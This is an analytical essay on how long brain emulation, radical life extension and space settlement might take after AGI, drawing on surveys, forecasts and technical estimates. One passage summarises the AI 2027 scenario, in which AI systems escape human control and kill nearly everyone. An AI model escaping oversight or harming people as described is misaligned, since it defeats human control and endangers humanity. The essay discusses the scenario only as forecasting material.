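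These forecasts are weaker evidence about the gap than the number of participants suggests. More than 500 people answered the question about 2100, but they didn't have to consider AGI when answering. Some probably extrapolated from current rockets and space budgets, while others may have assumed that machines would do most of the work. The median doesn't separate the two groups.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

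Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023 and had a 15% response rate. Its central milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work, so it should arrive later than AGI, which covers only cognitive work. The wait for brain emulation, radical life extension or space settlement would therefore be shorter if counted from this milestone than from AGI.

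The researchers didn't have to forecast uploading, life extension or settlement. Some of them had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and then estimate the chance that it will dramatically raise the rate of technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 298 responses to this question, with medians of 20% for such a change within two years and 80% within thirty. Other participants estimated when AI would be vastly better than humans. Grace and colleagues compare the medians with those from two earlier rounds:

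| Event after high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic acceleration of technology within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatic acceleration of technology within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

If the chance that acceleration has happened rises in a straight line from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty, it reaches 50% after sixteen years. If acceleration is instead equally likely to begin in any year of that period, given that it hasn't begun already, the 50% point comes after eleven and a half years. Strictly, the medians of two sets of answers don't describe any one person's view, but a researcher who gave both median answers would probably expect to wait more than a decade.

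Such a delay would greatly lengthen the gap. In the earlier emulation example, with 17 years of work left, a tenfold speed-up from the first day gave a gap of 1.7 years. If the speed-up began 11.5 years later, researchers would finish the remaining 5.5 years of work in about six months, making the gap 12 years. A twentyfold speed-up would then shorten the gap by only three more months, because most of the work would already have been done at the old speed.

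The question's format may have made the wait look longer than the researchers expect. Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by each of several fixed years, and others for the year when it would reach each of several fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The acceleration question used only fixed years. If that format had as strong an effect there, the wait of eleven to sixteen years would shrink to between six and eight.

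The medians of 20% and 80% have not changed since 2016, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence has moved fourteen years earlier. This stability is weak evidence that the numbers are right. The researchers may have a stable view of what follows human-level AI, whenever it arrives, but people also choose round numbers like these to mean "unlikely" and "likely" when they have no worked-out model.

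The researchers were also divided over the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would improve AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

Grace and colleagues asked which occupations machines would automate last. Computer and mathematical occupations came first, with 91 answers, and the life, physical and social sciences came second, with 77. Brain emulation, radical life extension and space settlement all depend on scientists in the second group. Respondents who work in computing may overrate the difficulty of their own jobs, and they know less about laboratories than about software.

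The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also expect a slower move to superintelligence than Metaculus members do. Their median estimate is a 60% chance that it takes no more than thirty years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. The median wait on Metaculus is only 28 months, even though it starts earlier, from weak AGI. Different standards for superintelligence explain some of the gap, since Grace and colleagues asked about AI that is vastly better than humans in all professions. Metaculus also attracts people especially interested in AI forecasting, who may take fast progress more seriously than the average researcher does.

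Even so, the Metaculus forecasts for the economy imply a moderate acceleration. In October 2026, the median forecast for annual growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.4%, compared with roughly 3% in recent years, and a quarter of the forecasts were above 11.6%. Forecasters also expected 6.5% of people to still be living in extreme poverty. Someone who thought all technology would be advancing ten times faster by then would probably forecast higher growth, although output is a poor measure of research, and laboratories could speed up long before growth did.

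Dating the arrival of advanced AI is a more serious problem for the surveys than estimating the wait that follows. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds almost the same as asking about every task. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. The questions about occupations came after a series of questions on particular jobs, so respondents may have thought more concretely about the obstacles.

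The difference persists in the next round, which AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, from 1,580 respondents in December 2024. The Metaculus date for the first human brain emulation, November 2073, is more than thirty years after the first of these dates and twenty-four years before the second. Subtracting medians is unreliable in any case, but here the choice between two similar definitions of human-level AI reverses the order in which it and emulation arrive.

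The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its sample. Those researchers see the newest systems first, so underrepresenting them would bias the results in the other direction. The answers to the 2024 round were also more than eighteen months old when they were published.

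### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, has gaps much shorter than any of these medians. In the story, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, and machines take over most cognitive work in 2027 and 2028. The story has two endings. In one, the AI systems escape human control and kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. In the other ending, humans keep control and start to settle the solar system around 2030.

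In both endings, space settlement begins two or three years after 2027 or 2028, by robots in the first and people in the second. Brain scanning arrives after about the same interval, but a stored scan becomes an emulation only when somebody runs it. In the first ending, coexistence has ended because the humans are dead, so the scans don't show how long living people would wait for uploading.

In the story, the gaps are short because superintelligent systems direct a fast-growing robot economy, and the robots build whatever the next technology needs. Its dates are only as reliable as the assumption that factories, mines and laboratories can grow that quickly. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland revise their AGI dates, the other dates in the story move by the same amount, and settlement still comes two or three years after AGI.

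A scenario's dates can be earlier than its authors' median estimates, though readers can easily mistake them for best estimates. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later. The most likely year normally comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so a scenario that puts every event at its most likely date will be faster than its authors' medians. A detailed scenario is also less probable than any of its parts. If it needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 17% chance.

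Asking experts to rate scenarios doesn't necessarily produce a probability either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* first presented this as a plain probability, but the institute restored the original wording after criticism.

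The share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that 23 out of every 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, would give the same answer. The first expert might see no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The panellists will also choose whichever scenario is the closest match, so they could choose the rapid one even if many of its events had not happened.

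## Step-by-step estimates for brain emulation

Metaculus forecasters gave a date for brain emulation without saying which steps they expected to take so long. A few researchers have estimated the steps one by one, though emulation doesn't yet work even for a worm with 300 neurons. Their estimates depend mostly on what they assume about AI. Without AGI, Sandberg's model gives a median of 2064, and Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well. A 2026 forum memo estimates that emulation would take only seven to twenty months once very advanced AI exists.

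### How to copy a brain

Researchers first record neural activity in a living animal, because a dead brain shows how neurons connect but not what they do. Electrodes detect individual electrical spikes but reach at most a few thousand cells. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. Filming covers up to a million cells at once, but often at only 1 to 30 frames per second, too slow to separate the spikes of many kinds of neuron.

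To map the wiring, researchers then preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Neuroscientists call the finished map a connectome.

The model is a large set of equations, one for each neuron, connected according to the connectome. Even a simple model neuron with a few connections has hundreds of adjustable values, such as the strength of a connection or the time the cell needs to recover after firing. Researchers adjust these values until the model's activity matches the recordings. They then test the model on recordings they had held back, or connect it to a simulated body and see whether it behaves like the animal.

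A real brain also rewires itself as it works. Connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones grow over days and weeks. This plasticity is how animals learn, and most existing models leave it out. According to the forum memo, such a "frozen" model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a new memory.

Editions of the 2025 report differ on whether a frozen model, one without plasticity, counts as an emulation. In one edition, Zanichelli and colleagues include full plasticity in their checklist for a minimal emulation. In the edition on the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) don't list plasticity, and they accept neurons without internal parts and time steps just fast enough for spikes. A laboratory could meet this looser standard years before the stricter one.

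### Worms, fish, flies and mice

The table gives the state of the work in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons.

| Brain | Neurons | Largest recording | Wiring | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons | About ten complete connectomes | Zigzag crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Several brains photographed, proofreading under way | Eye movements, swimming with a moving background |
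| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a million neurons | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons proofread | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists published its first connectome in 1986, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, covers 136 neurons and drives a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag but cannot learn.

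This is partly because a connectome leaves out some signals. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi's group switched on single neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from the connections. The worm's genes encode more than 300 signalling peptides, and no simulation includes them.

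Data is also scarce. Simeon's group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If errors kept falling at the same rate as data grew, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to film. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. He expects a fish or an insect to come first. His reply is a fair explanation for the missing recordings, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the peptides, because larger brains also use hundreds of these chemical signals and researchers can measure only a few of them in action.

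The zebrafish project may give a better test. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed tasks, then photographed the same brain slice by slice, so they can check how far its wiring predicts its activity. When Schons wrote, they expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

In 2024, a Berkeley group built a model of the fly brain from its complete connectome and fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons. The resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model did not simulate flight or learning.

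The fish method can't be used on a human brain because no current method can record every neuron. A full recording would need 17.2 trillion data points per second, by Schons's count, while the best current method captures 20 million, by recording a million neurons 20 times a second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the project's short summary, puts the growth in data acquisition at roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years, and physical limits might stop the growth before then. Emulating a human brain this century therefore probably depends on learning, in small animals, how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, wiring and molecules, and no one yet knows whether that will work.

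Existing simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have the same problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple model neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The run shows that the hardware is within reach, but the model had almost none of the data needed to copy a particular person's brain.

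### The price of a wiring diagram

Mapping has improved much faster than recording. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, costing $200–300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million, though he also puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions in the same essay.

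He bases this on three advances. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell brain tissue up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve individual connections. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that show up as different colours, which makes the neurons easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Google Research released in May 2025, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The network scores whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron, and the software rejects implausible joins.

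An eightyfold saving would cut the cost of proofreading one rodent neuron from about $1,000 to about $12.50. That is nearly low enough for a billion-dollar mouse connectome, which Schons calculates requires a total cost of $10 per neuron. A human connectome at the same price would require a total cost of one cent per neuron, so proofreading alone would still be more than a thousand times too expensive.

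Extrapolating from mouse costs, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Yet he expects the first human emulation, which needs a connectome and much else, to cost tens of billions in total. Both estimates can be right only if mapping becomes several times cheaper by the 2040s. That is plausible, since the mapping cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals.

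### Dates without AGI

In Sandberg's model, the last of three technologies to arrive decides the date:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience))

For each scenario, Sandberg randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on models of neurons' electrical behaviour, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He fitted curves to past computer prices to find when that budget would buy enough computing power. He assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would start at some point in the thirty years after 2014 and succeed about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years. He gave neuroscience the same starting date but a standard deviation of thirty years, because he had no good way to predict its progress.

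The median date for emulation is 2064. The middle half of the results runs from 2053 to 2080, and emulation has only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become good enough. If we include those scenarios and interpolate between the quartiles, the chance of emulation reaches 50% in about 2072, close to the Metaculus median of November 2073. With an older set of computer prices, 51% of the scenarios fail, so the chance never reaches 50%. Sandberg warns against taking these failure rates as serious estimates.

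Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, which now looks too pessimistic. On the forum memo's figures, running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, within his range of budgets. If electrical models of neurons are detailed enough, sufficient hardware already exists. His median should then move earlier, since the scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience tend to finish sooner. A surprise also becomes more likely, since Sandberg notes that when neuroscience is the bottleneck, success can come suddenly after a long period without apparent progress.

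Schons works upwards from small brains, with dates that he bases on expert interviews and technological trends.

| Brain | Expected date | Cost | Further delay he allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish larva or fly | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | About $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

He says the mouse and human costs could easily be ten times higher. The human date depends on success with a small brain first, and the delays he allows for would move it to somewhere between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His estimate is therefore closer to Sandberg's than the two headline dates suggest.

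Schons expects the first human emulation in the 2040s, but it would be a generic human mind with nobody's memories, because researchers would combine data from many brains to fill gaps in their recordings. He regards copying a particular person as a further, more speculative step, so using his date to calculate how long people would wait to upload themselves gives too short an answer.

Alstott's point about missing bottlenecks applies to both estimates. If three independent technologies each have an 80% chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all three will be ready is 51%. With ten such technologies, it is 11%. Sandberg's estimate includes three technologies, while Schons mentions dozens of steps that depend on one another. One possible bottleneck is the number of kinds of molecules a scan must identify. Current staining methods can show about twenty in the same piece of tissue,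 but Schons thinks researchers might discover they need hundreds, which would require a technique that doesn't exist.

### The timetable after AGI

The forum memo gives the most detailed estimate of the time from AGI to emulation. The news aggregator PulseAugur names the memo's author as djbinder, who is very probably Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher. Both djbinder's forum profile and Binder's staff page at Coefficient Giving list a physics doctorate and a post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The memo draws mainly on the 2025 report.

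Binder assumes that advanced AI will do all the thinking almost instantly, including proofreading the connectome, choosing the best experiments and writing the simulation software. That leaves laboratory work that has to be done in order.

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Growing two to four batches of neurons, at one to three months each |
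| Testing on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning a mouse brain, running it and comparing its behaviour, probably more than once |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preserving, swelling, staining and photographing the tissue |
| Total | 7–20 months | |

Binder states his result in two ways that don't quite match. In one heading, he says emulation will take at least about a year after AGI. In his summary, he says it could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after. The summary seems closer to what he actually expects, since the heading gives only a minimum.

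The timetable implies a speed-up of 10 to 29 times. In the earlier worked example, about 17 years of work remained when AGI arrived, and the timetable allows 7 to 20 months for it. The true factor would be higher, because Binder's target is a particular person who can learn, while Schons's is a generic brain.

### What could lengthen or shorten it

Binder's timetable counts from AGI, which is too early because he describes the AI that removes every obstacle except the physical ones as superintelligent. If AI took two years to get from AGI to superintelligence, the first emulation might come between two and a half and four years after AGI. Some of the work could start during those two years, so the correction to his timetable would be at most two years.

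He also assumes that most steps work with few repeats. The midpoints of the three ranges add up to 13.5 months. If each attempt at a step had a 50% chance of success and researchers had to repeat the step in full until it worked, the average total would double to 27 months. The odds for the first step may be lower than that, because no one has tried to work out the complete rules by which any type of neuron changes, and the human brain has somewhere between a hundred and a thousand types.

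Small errors in those rules could also matter a lot. Binder points out that common drugs, a night without sleep or a single genetic variant can change how a person learns and feels. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem fine at first and then drift into something like permanent intoxication. Finding such errors takes time because the emulation has to run long enough to show them. At five times the speed of a living brain, the fastest he thinks possible, one simulated year would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million.

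Money is a harder constraint than the table suggests. Binder calculates that it would take about 16,000 microscopes to scan a human brain in one year, or 64,000 to do it in three months. The world makes a few hundred such research microscopes per year. He thinks factories could build the rest while researchers study neurons, but somebody would have to order billions of dollars' worth of equipment before knowing which molecules it must detect. The 16,000 figure also assumes that engineers can combine a very fast type of microscope with a method of preparing tissue that has so far worked only on slower types. A three-month scan with the slower microscopes would need 3.6 million of them.

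He estimates that the equipment for a fast scan would cost roughly $10 billion. The experiments on neurons could add $100 million to $10 billion, depending on whether they require a million measurements or a hundred million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, though Binder notes that the figure has no source and may be several times too low. A rich government or AI company could afford this, but the schedule requires one of them to decide to fund it almost as soon as AGI arrives.

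A better scanner could shorten the timetable, but not by much. Even if scanning took no time, learning how neurons change would still take 3 to 12 months, and researchers would still have to test the result on a mouse. Binder doubts that even superintelligence could find a better scanner, because a person's wiring amounts to about two petabytes of information, spread through more than a litre of tissue in features 15 nanometres across, and no known method can read that much from a living brain without damaging it. He admits he hasn't looked hard for alternatives. He dismisses X-ray imaging partly because it is far too slow today, although his preferred microscopes also need to become 56 times faster.

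Replacing cell experiments with simulations would save more. Better algorithms might let AI use the physics of the molecules in a connection between neurons to calculate how that connection changes, and one batch of real neurons would then be enough to check the answer. At current prices, a simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one, so this saving depends on large improvements in software. This is probably the step in the pipeline where superintelligence could help most.

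On balance, Binder's estimate seems more likely to be too short than too long. One to four years is a reasonable range for the first emulation of a particular person, given superintelligence and a willing funder. Without a funder, the wait has no obvious upper limit.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

Robin Hanson argues that brain emulation would arrive before designed AI, because copying a mind doesn't require knowing how to design one. An engineer can copy a program to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as the new machine imitates the old one accurately. Hanson thinks people could similarly scan a brain, model its cells and run the result without any theory of intelligence. He also expected designing AI to take perhaps centuries at the pace of earlier decades.

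The usual reply is that brain research will succeed, but that emulation won't be its first product. Long before researchers can copy a whole brain, they will know a lot about how parts of it learn. An AI developer can use that knowledge without copying anyone's memories or getting every cell type right. The forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project is much more likely to solve between 5% and 95% of the problems than nearly all of them, and that partial solutions would contribute to AI development.

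Hanson has a good answer to this, which is that knowing how a cell responds to its inputs is different from knowing why billions of cells together can do mathematics. The fly model reproduces feeding, but AI developers have not learned a new training method from it. An emulation project could in principle collect all the cell-level facts it needs without improving our understanding of intelligence.

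The history of machine learning supports Hanson on this narrow point. A largely AI-written appendix to Binder's memo lists twenty important advances in the field and credits neuroscience with a direct role in only two: the idea of a neural network in 1958 and convolutional networks, which process images, in 1989. Later advances, including the design behind today's language models, came from engineering and mathematics. If brain research has contributed so little to AI, partial success at emulation might also contribute little.

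But the same history undermines the rest of his case. Designed AI has advanced quickly without much help from brain research, so it doesn't need partial knowledge of the brain to arrive before emulation. If it stalled for lack of an idea from neuroscience, partial knowledge would become valuable and the usual reply would apply. Emulation would come first only if AI stalled for decades while neuroscience supplied everything needed to copy a brain without turning up anything useful to AI designers. Sandberg's model gives a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040, or 10% with the older computer prices. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by then should put the chance of emulation coming first at about that level at most.

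### From one emulation to many

The first emulation would be extremely expensive to run. Binder's central estimate is 20,000 top-end chips, mostly because of the memory required. A brain has about 170 trillion connections, and the computer must keep the state of each one quickly accessible even when it is inactive. The estimate assumes that programmers can leave out some of the weakest connections. If they can't leave out any, it rises to 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour, and if they can leave out most of them, it falls to 10,000 chips and $20,000 an hour.

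If an emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run and worked at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. Binder compares this with $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. If the price of computing halved every two years, the slower emulation would match the professional's rate in about 15 years. AI might make computing cheaper faster than that, or find a much more compact way to represent a brain, but Binder could not say how much of a person's long-term character a compact version would lose.

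The supply of chips is a further limit. He expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million of these chips at the end of 2026. That would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else, or 20 with one percent of them.

Scanning would limit uploading even if computing became almost free. Each new upload requires scanning and destroying another brain, and a set of microscopes that takes three months per brain can scan four people a year. Scanning a thousand people a year would require 16 million microscopes of the type Binder describes.

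## Biological limits on the arrival of radical life extension

Researchers could test a brain emulation as soon as it ran, but they can't know that a treatment adds thirty years to human life until people have lived those years. Dario Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could double the human lifespan within ten years. Such a treatment could exist by then, even if nobody could yet show that it worked.

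### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) measures his timeline from the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, directs laboratory robots or human technicians, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a stricter standard than AGI, so an interval measured from AGI should be somewhat longer than his.

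Amodei's argument depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a little more intelligence improves the result of a task. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from extra pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to divide may gain nothing from an extra genius. He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, a lack of good data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around most of them over time, for example by developing cell tests to replace slow animal experiments.

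Amodei thinks biology could gain a lot from intelligence because more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once. Amodei therefore expects progress to speed up at least tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would have to work the first time.

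Among other results, he expects a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thinks mind uploading will probably take longer than ten years even with powerful AI, which would put life extension before emulation. Binder's much shorter timetable for emulation makes the opposite order more likely.

Amodei has largely kept to this view. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling of human lifespans within five to ten years "not at all crazy" if it would otherwise take a century, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that clinical trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could process them. *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?* (Chinen, 2026) reports his latest forecast, that powerful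 AI will arrive about one to four years after early 2026. If the doubling followed five to ten years later, it would come between about 2032 and 2040.

### How much work remains

A tenfold speed-up gives a gap of ten years only if a hundred years of work remain. Amodei bases the hundred years on the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75, and he thinks another doubling would be in line with that trend. He knows that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths, but he still relies on the trend.

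This is the weakest step in his argument, because much of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy came from fewer children dying of infections. In the United States, a 65-year-old could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and just under 18 in 2000. If AI compressed another century of such progress into ten years, 65-year-olds would gain about six years of life.

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add about eight years to life. Adding 75 years would take more than nine halvings, which would bring the risk at every age below one six-hundredth of its present level. Curing any single disease would add far fewer years. Curing all cancer, for example, would add only about three years to life expectancy, because many of those saved would soon get another disease of old age.

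The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from national death records in their 2024 paper, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. In the several long-lived populations they studied, average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan didn't, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Gains in life expectancy also slowed. The paper's upper estimates for survival to age 100 are 15% of women and 5% of men, according to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* in the German journal sportärztezeitung.

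Those estimates assume that nobody slows ageing itself. In *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, Flood quotes Olshansky, who calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on the biology of ageing to break through it.

Advocates of life extension reply that past trends come from medicine that treated the symptoms of ageing, so those trends can't predict what treatments for its causes would achieve. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* makes this case, but admits that no such treatment is yet widely available in clinics. Ottsjo's *Here we go again* goes further and says that the paper has no evidence for the claim in its title.

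The advocates are right that the old trends don't rule out treatments for ageing, but those trends don't support Amodei's doubling either. Drug development has also become more expensive. An OpenAI report on biomedical research says the cost doubles roughly every nine years, which would make a new drug almost fifty times as expensive after 50 years. Without AI, the next hundred years of research might therefore achieve less than the last hundred. If 300 years of research at the ordinary pace remain, a tenfold speed-up would bring radical life extension 30 years after advanced AI.

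### Whether biology could go ten times faster

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty argues that biology is short of fast experiments and good measurements. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, because each step takes between several hours and a day. Human cells divide about once a day. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes with unknown functions. Biologists also can't predict, without testing, whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene.

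Small faults can also waste a lot of time. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have to notice an oily film on a dish to find the cause without human help.

Some of these delays could shrink. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, and McCarty suggests replacing it with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Scientists could also run thousands of week-long experiments at once, so a tenfold speed-up is plausible for research that relies on such experiments. It is less plausible for ageing research, where one experiment can take years.

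Several commenters on LessWrong think Amodei's essay is too cautious. He assumes that AI much smarter than the best humans would add little, because other factors would hold it back. They doubt that anyone can be confident such an AI would find no way around those factors. One suggests that humanlike robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots could run more experiments at once, but a healthy mouse would still take two or three years to die of old age.

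### How long proof takes

Amodei concedes in a footnote that doctors might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing they had done so. No one alive is older than about 117, so nobody can turn 150 before about 2059. A 70-year-old who took a life-extending treatment in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2115.

Evidence of lower death rates would come much sooner. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 people aged 70, half would take the treatment. Roughly 2% of people that age in rich countries die within a year, so about 100 people in the untreated half would die in the first year. The table shows how long the trial would need to run to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in deaths.

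| What the treatment does | Length of trial |
|---|---|
| Halves the risk of dying immediately | Under a year |
| Halves the speed of ageing from 70 onwards | Six to seven years |
| Cuts the risk of dying by 10% | Ten to eleven years |

A treatment that reversed ageing would be much quicker to confirm than one that slowed it. A trial would take far longer in 40-year-olds than in older people, because few people die at that age.

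Even the fastest result in the table would show only that fewer people died over a few months. The benefit might wear off, or damage that the treatment didn't affect might kill people at 105 instead. Showing that a treatment adds thirty years would still take decades.

### Trial phases

Regulators normally require three phases of human trials before a company can sell a drug. The phase lengths below are typical, but trials for diseases that develop slowly can take longer.

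| Stage | Typical length | What AI could shorten | What AI can't easily shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety, in a few dozen people | Several months to a year | Choosing doses, preparing applications | Waiting for side effects |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred people | Several months to two years | Finding suitable patients | Waiting for the disease to respond |
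| Phase 3: proof of benefit, often in thousands of people | One to four years | Recruiting patients, handling data | Waiting for enough deaths, fractures or other outcomes |
| Regulator's review | Six months to a year | Preparing and checking documents | Agreement on what risks are acceptable |

Together these stages take about two to eight years, not counting the search for the drug, animal tests or pauses between phases. Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. But those trials took place during a pandemic, when many unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus within months. Trials of ageing treatments would take much longer to produce results.

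Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, argues that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate problems. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, shows why a higher success rate might not save much time. Researchers have an unusually good animal model, rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of osteoporosis Phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet a Phase 3 trial still follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

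Teslo attributes a forecast of one-year trials to Amodei, though it was Patel who supposed this in the interview. Amodei's essay gives about the same figure for a very effective drug, so Teslo's objection still applies to him. Her osteoporosis example is weaker against his claim about exceptional drugs, because a drug that prevented nearly all fractures could have a smaller or shorter trial, just as the treatment that halved deaths needed less than a year in the earlier calculation. The first treatments for ageing will probably have smaller effects, and their trials could be as slow as those for osteoporosis.

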